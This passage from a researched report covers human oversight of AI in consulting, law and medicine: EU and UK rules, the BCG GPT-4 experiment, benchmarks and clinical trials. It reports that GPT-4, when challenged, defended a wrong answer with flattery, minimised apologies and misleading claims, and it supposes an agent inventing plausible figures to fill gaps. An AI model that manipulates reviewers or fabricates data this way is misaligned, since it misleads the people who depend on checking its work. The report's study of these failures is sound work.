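The first task may affect more people than the second, since thousands of patients could lose their nearest doctor. Yet the Act barely regulates it, while applying its full requirements to a ranking of a dozen nurses. The lawmakers had reasons for this. Listed uses are easier to identify in advance than consequential ones, and rights against discrimination belong to individuals. But a consultancy cannot assume that its review matters less because the law doesn't require it.

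Classification also depends on the provider's intended use for the system, a test that is hard to apply to agents with many possible uses. Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. If the consultancy repurposes an agent that is not classed as high-risk to rank staff, it may take on the provider's duties, including Article 14. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

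A system on the high-risk list stays there even with a human in the loop, but a provider can claim an exemption if the system only does limited work. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the four conditions for this exemption, and a system needs to meet only one. It can perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already completed, prepare for an assessment, or detect patterns in past decisions, provided in this last case that it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A provider cannot claim the exemption for a system that profiles people, so the staff ranking probably would not qualify.

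Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in this exemption, because a system that officially only supports a human assessment may end up determining it when people rely on it too heavily. The provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies, and if it does, the provider no longer has to warn anyone about automation bias. Under the Omnibus, providers must still document their assessment and register the system. The Commission's draft would treat several linked systems, including cooperating agents, as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual.

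Human review of a report like the clinic one can have a direct legal effect under one rule, Article 50 of the Act. Deployers who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. If the clinic report were published, the consultant's review could therefore remove the need for disclosure, although Article 50 itself does not specify how thorough that review must be.

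### Automated decisions about individuals

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

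An organisation might try to get around the word "solely" by having a person sign off on each decision. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a bank then refused. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA, and the woman would have had to seek an explanation from a bank that might not know how the score was calculated.

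Laux and Ruschemeier read SCHUFA to mean that whether a decision is automated depends on how decisive the automated step was in the whole process, even if the person at the end had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that organisations could meet their duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. If the health authority simply dismissed whoever ranked last, the ranking might well count as the decision, regardless of who signed the letters. But patients couldn't invoke Article 22 against the clinic's closure, because it isn't a decision about any identified person.

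The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act lets organisations make most such decisions if they inform the person and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

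In both systems, an organisation that shows a human was meaningfully involved is exempt from the special safeguards for automated decisions. A person who got a cursory human review may therefore have to prove that it was cursory before being entitled to a proper one. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision.

### More than a token sign-off

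Regulators have tried to describe what a real review involves. In 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, EU data protection authorities said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In guidance on AI written before the 2025 Act, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office similarly said reviewers should weigh and interpret the AI's recommendation, consider additional factors and avoid applying the recommendation routinely.

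The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, rather than a procedural formality. It also recommends a presumption of automation where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone and design the oversight accordingly. The EDPS says this is practical advice and not a legal interpretation, but the approach fits well with SCHUFA.

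Authority is the easiest requirement for organisations to fake. The EDPS gives the example of England's exam regulator, Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

How often a reviewer follows the system is weaker evidence. Police in Durham, in northern England, used a tool that classed suspects by their risk of reoffending. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, partly because officers frequently followed the tool even though the decision was theirs. But officers would also frequently follow an accurate tool. As the calculations on rare errors showed, a good reviewer should hardly ever override a system that errs 2% of the time. A regulator who sees few overrides therefore has to find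 out what the reviewer looked at before agreeing.

### Contract, negligence and professional codes

For advice outside the AI Act's list, the consultant's duties come mainly from ordinary law. If the health authority were in England, its contract would normally include an implied promise by the consultancy to work with reasonable care and skill, but not a promise that its recommendation is right. In a dispute, a court would ask whether a reasonably competent consultant could have acted as this one did. Using an AI agent would not excuse skipping checks that such a consultant would have made. The law is still largely unsettled on how much checking a fluent and mostly accurate draft requires.

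The client could use the contract to fill some of this gap, by requiring the firm to disclose its use of AI, name the person who reviewed the report and hand over the agent's working files. But contract and negligence law mainly protect the client. Patients would rarely have a claim against the consultant and would have to challenge the authority's own decision instead, for instance by arguing that it failed to consult them properly.

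Professional codes constrain practitioners more in some fields than in others. A lawyer who neglects the rules can lose the right to practise. Management consultants in the UK need no licence. They can seek chartered status and join bodies with codes of conduct, but they can still work if they lose that status or membership.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, ties the amount of checking to the task. Lawyers remain responsible for their work and may not rely on generative AI without an appropriate degree of verification. But a lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries of some contracts with the originals, and found the summaries accurate, does not necessarily have to read every other contract in the set. This approach is sensible for repetitive work but works poorly for the clinic report, which is a single piece of advice with no similar documents to sample.

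Auditing already has much of what oversight rules aim for, including licensed professionals and a named partner responsible for each audit. In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published a review of how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including AI. The firms had procedures for certifying a tool before their auditors used it, but they were not formally monitoring how the tools affected audit quality. So even with clear personal responsibility, the firms could not show from their own measurements whether tools and reviewers together were producing better audits.

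### Do the rules ask for something people cannot do?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. Worse, he argues, the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the economist Johannes Walter, who similarly complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

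Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and the public could then review that case. His argument is strongest where officials process many similar cases with little information beyond the algorithm's output. It is weaker for a consultant who knows about the empty doctor's post, because her advantage does not depend on being generally better than the machine at spotting errors. His demand for evidence still applies to her firm, which ought to be able to say what its review has caught if it sells that review as a safeguard.

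A second objection is that rules requiring a named overseer make it easy to identify someone to blame. Crootof and colleagues borrow the idea of the moral crumple zone from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who developed it in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The term likens the human who takes the blame to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, operators attracted much of the blame although the design of the systems had made their situation hard to understand. The two accidents show that this can happen without anyone planning it, but they were selected as examples and cannot show how often it happens.

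Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty to address automation bias may be very hard to enforce. A single bad approval does not prove bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Proving it would usually require evidence from many decisions or an experiment, so they expect courts to depend on expert testimony about the conditions in which the reviewer worked.

Often nobody can establish what an unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example from Langer and colleagues in which a provider says its hiring system should select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which fails the provider's test. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, so a reviewer might reasonably consider the selection fair. EU discrimination law does not oblige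 the reviewer to adopt the provider's threshold, and it has relied less on such statistics and more on context.

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a provider anxious to comply might design its system to make reviewers too suspicious. In the error model, this would raise the rate at which reviewers spoil correct outputs, harming the deployer and the people affected. They propose that the technical standards under the Act should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, which would cover under-reliance as well. That would be an improvement, though courts would still have to choose among studies that disagree.

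The best reply to these objections accepts that reviewers miss errors but values them for other reasons. The affected person can ask a named reviewer for reasons, and the reviewer can reopen the decision. A court or professional body can also question the reviewer. An AI agent, unlike a registered professional, cannot be struck off a register. Crootof and colleagues describe this as a justificatory role, and it would keep some of its value even if the reviewer never made a decision more accurate.

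The reply answers Elish's objection only if the reviewer can really give reasons and change the outcome. Even then, it doesn't show that a person must approve a decision beforehand. A nurse who contests her place in the redundancy ranking needs a competent person to hear her case, but that person need not have approved the ranking. For the clinic report, the reply applies better to the client than to the patients. The board can question the consultant about the bus timetable, but a patient who has lost the clinic generally has no legal right to an answer from her.

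## Experiments with management consultants

The most direct evidence on how management consultants perform with AI comes from a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global strategy firm. Researchers from several business schools ran it with BCG, using OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable model available. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Two follow-up studies looked at how the consultants had worked with the AI.

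### The experiment at Boston Consulting Group

The 758 participants were early in their careers and made up about 7% of BCG's individual-contributor consultants. They had good reason to try hard, because honest effort counted towards their annual bonus, the bottom 5% lost that credit, and supervisors learned who was in the top 20%.

The researchers randomly assigned 385 consultants to a set of product-development tasks and the other 373 to a business case. Everyone first did a similar exercise without AI as a baseline. They then worked under one of three randomly assigned conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it effectively.

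The product group had to invent a shoe for an underserved market and plan its launch. Their 18 tasks included listing at least ten ideas, dividing the market into segments, drafting a press release and writing a memo to inspire employees. An executive from a large footwear company confirmed that the tasks covered that company's usual process. The researchers had tested the tasks to make sure GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts. Three business students independently graded each answer.

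The business case asked which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The averages for both kinds of task were:

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Product tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
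| Brand case: coherence of the advice, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the product tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and their answers scored about 32% higher for quality.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested in two ways whether the graders were simply rewarding polished prose. Adjusting for spelling and grammar mistakes barely changed the result. They also had design students with footwear experience grade all 18 answers again, and these graders found even larger gains, of 36% to 39%. But when design students rated only the creativity of each shoe idea, the gain was 12% to 14%. GPT-4 may have helped more with developing an idea than with coming up with a good one.

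Weaker consultants seemed to gain more from AI. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that, with AI, people in the lower half on the baseline exercise improved by 31% and those in the upper half by 11%. Some of that gap is probably regression to the mean, because a consultant who did badly on the baseline because of an off day would have improved on the next task with or without AI.

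The product results are good evidence of augmentation but no evidence of synergy, because the experiment had no condition in which GPT-4 worked alone. The researchers had chosen tasks that GPT-4 handled well from a simple prompt, so it is quite possible that its unedited answers would have scored as well as the consultants' versions. Without that fourth condition, a firm cannot tell from the results what its consultants added.

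### How the brand case misled people

Consultants given the business case advised the chief executive of a fictional company. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had to name the brand with the most potential and suggest how to improve it. BCG uses similar cases in its job interviews. The researchers adapted one so that consultants would do well on it but GPT-4 would fail if someone simply pasted in all the materials.

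The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed what the figures meant. GPT-4 was given the instructions, the figures and the notes. It handled the numbers correctly but did not account for how the notes changed their meaning, and it recommended the wrong brand.

Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with about 65% across the two groups given GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, even though consultants did not have to use its answer.

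Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the fall to over-reliance, which is consistent with consultants who had GPT-4 finishing 7 to 12 minutes sooner than those without it. But the averages don't show how many consultants noticed the clue and deferred to GPT-4 anyway, and how many let GPT-4 read the notes and never studied them. Both behaviors show automation bias, but the first group needs to trust their own reading more, while the second needs to study the notes themselves.

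The clue was also in the AI's input, so the case did not test contextual knowledge. It resembles a version of the clinic project in which someone mentions the empty doctor's post on page 30 of an interview transcript, but the agent fails to connect it with the drop in attendance. A careful reviewer can catch that mistake from the documents alone, and a better model might not make it. Neither would help if nobody had written down that the post was empty.

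The prompt overview slightly raised quality on the product tasks, but on the brand case the group that had it got 60% right, compared with 70.6% for the group with GPT-4 alone. The difference on the brand case is only suggestive, because a gap that large would occur by chance in nearly one experiment in ten if the overview had no effect. The overview group also finished the case about five minutes sooner than the group with GPT-4 alone, and the evidence for that difference is stronger. The overview may have encouraged consultants to rely on GPT-4 by teaching them to get more out of it. Training them to spot its mistakes might have a quite different effect.

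Perhaps the most worrying result for a firm is that AI made recommendations better written whether or not they were correct. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each one for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with AI scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without, after adjustment for their backgrounds. That puts wrong advice written with AI at about 7 out of 10, while correct advice written without AI averaged just under 6. A partner who judged these two groups of memos by how well they argued would therefore have tended to prefer the wrong ones. The comparison is rough, because only about 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong.

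The researchers call this uneven pattern a "jagged technological frontier". Tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall inside the frontier, where the AI does well, or outside it, and users cannot reliably tell which from the task itself. The experiment shows that the same model can improve performance on some consulting tasks and harm it on another. It cannot show how often either happens in practice, because the researchers designed each task to fall inside or outside the frontier, and designed only one to fall outside it.

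### Three ways of working with the AI

A follow-up study by Steven Randazzo and colleagues examined how 244 of the consultants worked on the brand case. That number equals the combined size of the two AI groups, 125 with the prompt overview and 119 without. The researchers had time-stamped records of each consultant's prompts and GPT-4's replies, and interviewed participants afterwards.

In the *Fortune* article *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, four of the researchers report that 60% of the consultants worked in continuous dialogue with GPT-4 (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026). These "cyborgs" used it at every step, broke the problem into parts, objected to answers and asked for new ones. They decided what needed doing but left much of the method to the AI.

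Another 14%, the "centaurs", directed the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for narrow jobs, such as explaining a method or improving text they had written. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a consultant who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, then did the calculation in Excel. Some in this group also felt uneasy about taking credit for work the AI had done.

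The remaining 27%, the "self-automators", handed the task to the AI. They typically pasted all the material into one or two prompts and accepted the output. Of these, 44% (about one in eight of all 244 consultants) did not change a word, although they knew that someone would evaluate their work. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* reports that the researchers think handing tasks to AI is probably more common in ordinary offices.

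The consultants who directed the analysis themselves were the most accurate. They were about as persuasive as those in continuous dialogue with the AI, and both groups were more persuasive than those who handed the task over. The researchers also think that directing the analysis deepened people's business knowledge, that continuous dialogue mostly taught them to work with AI, and that handing the task over did neither. The evidence for these differences in learning is weaker, because chat records and interviews can show how people worked and what they felt they had learned, but not how well they would do the next case alone.

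The consultants chose their own way of working, so the study can't show whether directing the analysis themselves made them more accurate. Those who kept control may have been better or more careful analysts, and might have got the case right however they used GPT-4. Cause could also run the other way, since a consultant who spotted the clue in the interview notes early had a reason to stop following the AI. The prompt overview, which about half of the 244 consultants had seen, may also have nudged them towards one style. Candelon and colleagues recommend that firms train everyone to direct the analysis themselves where accuracy matters most, but researchers would have to assign people at random to the different ways of working to find out whether this helps.

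The most accurate group was also small, at around 34 people. If the 244 are the two AI groups, about 159 of them chose the right brand. The other 210 would then have been right about 60% of the time if all 34 chose correctly, and at most 65% of the time, since they did worse than the 34. So the large majority of AI users, most of whom engaged with GPT-4 at length, did much worse as a group than consultants who had no AI.

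A firm checking its own reviewers can't tell from an approval log whether a consultant argued with the AI for an hour before accepting the final version or accepted the first draft in a minute. Candelon and colleagues therefore advise against judging people's engagement by how often they edit or accept the AI's output, and would look at the whole exchange instead. The regulator in the previous section who sees few overrides has the same problem.

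### What happened when consultants questioned the answer

A second study by Randazzo and colleagues suggests why continuous dialogue may not have protected reviewers here, even though it should have helped by giving them many chances to challenge a wrong answer. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output on the brand case, and a record of 4,339 prompts. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244. Most likely, 244 people did the case and 72 of them tried to check the answer. If so, many of the prompts may come from the wider group, since 72 people would have had to write about 60 each.

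The consultants asked for clarification, pointed out inconsistencies and proposed alternatives. GPT-4's replies usually defended the original recommendation, and became more forceful the more the consultants challenged it. At first the replies added statistics and analysis that supported the same brand. If the consultant persisted, they shifted to apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and openness. After further challenges they combined all of these with appeals to credibility and logic, and the exchange came to resemble a sales pitch more than a collaboration.

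Some of GPT-4's replies would have been hard to argue with in the moment. It apologised for errors while describing them as minor, and once suggested that the user had not supplied any financial data. It told consultants that their assessments were correct and referred to what "we" had found, but did not change its recommendation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to set aside their own expert judgement. GPT-4's confident defence of a wrong answer sometimes convinced even consultants who had asked it to check its own work.

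The researchers call this "persuasion bombing", which implies that GPT-4 intended to persuade, but chat records cannot establish intent. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 had learned to produce agreeable, well-supported text, and produced more of it when consultants asked it to justify an answer. This could affect a tired consultant in much the same way as deliberate persuasion.

The study documents what GPT-4 wrote but provides little evidence of how much harm its replies did. It had no comparison group whose AI answered challenges neutrally, so its results cannot show how many of the wrong recommendations came from these replies and how many the consultants would have made anyway. It also covered only a case in which the AI was wrong. When an AI is right, a reviewer needs it to defend its answer with more evidence, and a model that gave way to every objection would be useless for checking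 anything. An AI should change its replies in response to sound objections but not unsound ones, and researchers can measure this only by making both kinds of objection.

Downes (2026), an education researcher and blogger, also objects that the AI dates from 2023 and that the case may not have a "correct" answer. If it doesn't, he argues, GPT-4 was doing what a business student might do when a professor disagrees. He adds that language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer, so one should expect them to defend it.

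The objection about the answer is only partly right. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% chose the same brand, which would be surprising if the choice were arbitrary. But they all worked for the firm that helped write the case, and the company in it was fictional, so no later event could prove them right or wrong. The result shows that GPT-4 led people away from the conclusion that trained consultants normally reach from those documents. That is a failure when the documents support only one conclusion, but it would be harder to call it a failure in the clinic case, where experienced consultants could read the same files and disagree about which clinic should close.

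The objection about the model's age is stronger. The study tested only GPT-4, and later models have been trained differently, so it can't establish how a model from late 2026 responds when a consultant challenges it. Experiments on political persuasion point to the same mechanism in other models. The Decoder reports that, of eight strategies tested, flooding people with facts and evidence worked best and was 27% more convincing than a basic prompt. But the researchers had told those models to persuade, so the results don't show whether a newer model would respond this way to a professional checking its work without being told to.

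A firm can test how the AI model it uses responds to challenges without waiting for researchers to do so. It could take a finished project with a known mistake, challenge the AI on the mistake and on several correct findings, and see which answers change. Until it knows the results, its consultants would do better to check a disputed figure against the original spreadsheet than to ask the AI whether it is sure. Randazzo and colleagues likewise recommend checking facts outside the chat and having a second AI criticise the first.

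### How far AI alone has come by late 2026

Whether a consultant can still improve an AI's work depends on how often the AI is wrong on its own. GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and its successors do far more of a consultant's job without help. Several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) are meant to measure how much of the job they can do.

Among benchmarks with published scores, the closest to consulting is APEX-Agents, from Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* describes it as a test of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that agents carry out with ordinary office software. Experts write the tasks and the marking criteria. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* measures how accurately agents do a financial analyst's research. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a newer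 benchmark at the start of November. It covers eleven fields, chosen because the most capable AI should earn the most in them. They include finance and law but not consulting.

| Benchmark | Best result | Model and date |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents (Mercor) | 75.5% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, September 2026 |
| Finance Agent (Vals AI) | 69.5% | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
| GDPx (Kan and colleagues) | 12% | Best model at launch, November 2026 |

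These scores come from models released within a few months of one another, so the range from 12% to 75.5% mostly reflects how hard the tasks are and how strictly they are marked. A claim that AI can do a certain percentage of professional work means little without the name of the test. The APEX-Agents figure combines three professions, so it isn't a score for consulting alone. It predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest models now available. Its margin of error is nearly five points, so the top two models could easily rank in the opposite order.

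In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experienced professionals compare a model's finished document with one that a human expert produced for the same task, without knowing which is which. A model can therefore do well by matching ordinary professional quality, even if its answer would fail a strict list of criteria. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy when AI's effects are concentrated in a few. Their own selection deliberately leaves out government, and much public-sector consulting with it, which makes it less useful for this report.

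A benchmark specifically for management consulting appeared on 1 December 2026. Thailand Business News published the announcement, *Top-MC Benchmark Released, Exposes Frontier Model Limitations in Management Consulting* (2026), from ExpertCrowd, a platform that Toptal AI runs for training and improving AI models. The headline may well be right, but the company benefits if AI developers believe their models need more expert training.

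Mercor has a similar interest. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company has spent two years building the means both to train and to evaluate leading models. A model could therefore score well partly because it had trained on similar tasks, which would make its score a poor guide to unfamiliar work, though this does not make Mercor's scores wrong.

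Few benchmarks report how people do on the same tasks. The one comparison from Mercor is Barton (2026), *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, in which 12 junior accountants attempted simplified, well-defined versions of four accounting tasks without AI. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got everything right in all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the average accountant.

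AI has done less well on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. However, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI advertises professional outputs that "match industry standards". Both the result and the claim could be true, since a document can look like good professional work and still not be what a particular employer needed.

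Under the earlier error model, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils 5% of correct outputs would cut the AI's error rate on APEX-Agents from 24.5% to about 14%, if every failed task counted as an error she could fix. On Barton's accounting tasks, where the AI made no mistakes, she would introduce errors into 5% of the work. A consultancy's projects contain both kinds of task, often in the same report. She should probably check the agent's routine calculations only when she has a specific reason to doubt them, and spend her time on the parts where it still fails.

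A high benchmark score does not guarantee that an agent did the work honestly, and cheating may be harder to spot than an honest mistake. If an agent fills a gap in the clinics' travel times with invented figures that fit the rest of the table, the consultant would have to check a sample of the table's figures against the timetable to find them, because they would not look odd.

### What benchmarks leave out

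Benchmarks cover only a small part of professional work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to an official list of American occupations and their tasks. The benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, and 208 of 923 occupations had even one task with at least five test questions. Coverage was higher in business and finance (33 of 48 occupations) than in management (21 of 56).

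Much of what benchmarks leave out would be hard to add. Most fix the goal before the work starts, because otherwise nobody could mark the result. A consultant's client may change the goal halfway through, or discover from an early draft that it asked the wrong question. The health authority, for example, might learn in week three that a neighbouring authority would share the cost of a building, which would change what the project is about. DeliverBench, the test of whole projects described earlier, comes closer to real consulting than most because new material and client comments arrive as the agent works. But the comments are supplied ready-made, so the agent does not have to notice that a board member has gone quiet or work out whom to ask about it.

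Benchmarks also leave out conflicts between the people affected. Benchmark writers can't write a criterion that says how much longer a journey patients ought to accept so that the authority can save money. A model could therefore meet every criterion, such as "compares journey times for all three clinics", without addressing the board's hardest question.

The omission most relevant to the reviewer is contextual knowledge that is not in the files. Fair tests exclude it by design, because an agent cannot be expected to find the answer unless the files contain everything needed for it. The BCG case likewise put its clue in the interview notes. Yet a consultant who is less accurate overall than the AI can still use contextual knowledge to improve the AI's work.

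## Experiments with doctors, recruiters and lawyers

The BCG experiment did not test GPT-4 alone, so it could show augmentation but not synergy. Experiments in other fields more often test the AI alone as well.

### Augmentation without synergy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were older kinds that classify or predict, not chatbots.

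Hedges' g puts different tasks on one scale by dividing each difference in average performance by the typical spread of individual scores. By this measure, there was augmentation on average, because people with AI beat people alone by 0.64. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But there was no synergy on average, because the pairs did 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone.

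The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People scored 81% on the birds alone and 90% with the AI. On the reviews they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, it becomes harder for a pair to beat both as AI improves, unless people know something the AI doesn't.

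The type of task mattered too. The pair fell short of the better performer by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, but came out ahead by 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The second figure rests on only 34 results and could easily be zero, so it is only mildly encouraging for consultants, who write reports. The difference between the two kinds of task is better established.

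These results are now dated because so few of the experiments used generative AI. The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that updates itself, using AI agents to find studies and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 run, described in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, and excluding the eight most unusual ones reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

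So the pattern does not seem to be limited to older AI. It may not hold for the newest models, though, because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, and few of those can have tested models as strong as the ones now on sale. Small experiments also reported larger gains, so the benefit over people working alone may be overstated. About 93% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what any particular firm should expect.

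Vaccaro and colleagues also found more augmentation and synergy where people and AI did separate parts of a task. But in nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its answer and a person made the final decision, which is roughly what happens when a professional signs off on a draft. The comparison is exploratory, and tasks that divide neatly may be easier to share. AI explanations were associated with more augmentation in the new analysis but made no difference in the 2024 one, so it would be unwise to rely on them yet.

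### Doctors working with language models

Medicine has the most experiments on professionals, but few of them compare clinicians with and without a language model. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Combining two of them gave an estimated 59% improvement in diagnostic accuracy, but the result was compatible with anything from a 92% fall to a 33-fold rise. The models saved no time overall. Clinicians wrote better notes with them, but about 26% to 36% of the output contained factual errors, similar to the well-written wrong advice in the BCG experiment.

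A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) shows how a good AI can fail to help. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases using their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the scores: 76% with GPT-4, 74% without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The two-point gain could easily be chance. Beside the bird and hotel tasks, the trial completes a set of three quite different outcomes:

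| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Synergy |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation only |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% | No clear gain |

Unlike the BCG consultants, who followed GPT-4 when it was wrong, these doctors made little use of it when it was right. Both groups had a capable model and final say over the answer, but no way to tell which of the model's answers to accept. Telling both groups to trust AI more, or less, would have helped one and harmed the other.

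Later experiments have found larger gains. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mid-level doctors' accuracy rose from 42% to 69% and senior doctors' from 59% to 83%. No comparison group diagnosed the cases twice without AI, so part of the improvement may come from the second look, though a second look alone probably would not add about 25 points. Rare diseases also suit this kind of help, because a doctor who would never have thought of a disease may recognise that it fits once the AI suggests it.

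The best evidence of benefit comes from narrower work with real patients. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. The readers were looking for one kind of thing in one kind of image. Sánchez concludes that AI has improved clinicians' performance in bounded detection tasks like this one, but not yet in open-ended diagnosis, for which the review includes only the GPT-4 trial.

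### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 study by Qazi and colleagues, tested whether 44 doctors in Pakistan could spot bad advice after training. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

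Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the second group did as well as the first on the sound half, they got the diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors, though that is still most of them despite the wrong advice.

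In the trial, a course in AI literacy, which is roughly what EU law now encourages, was not enough. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

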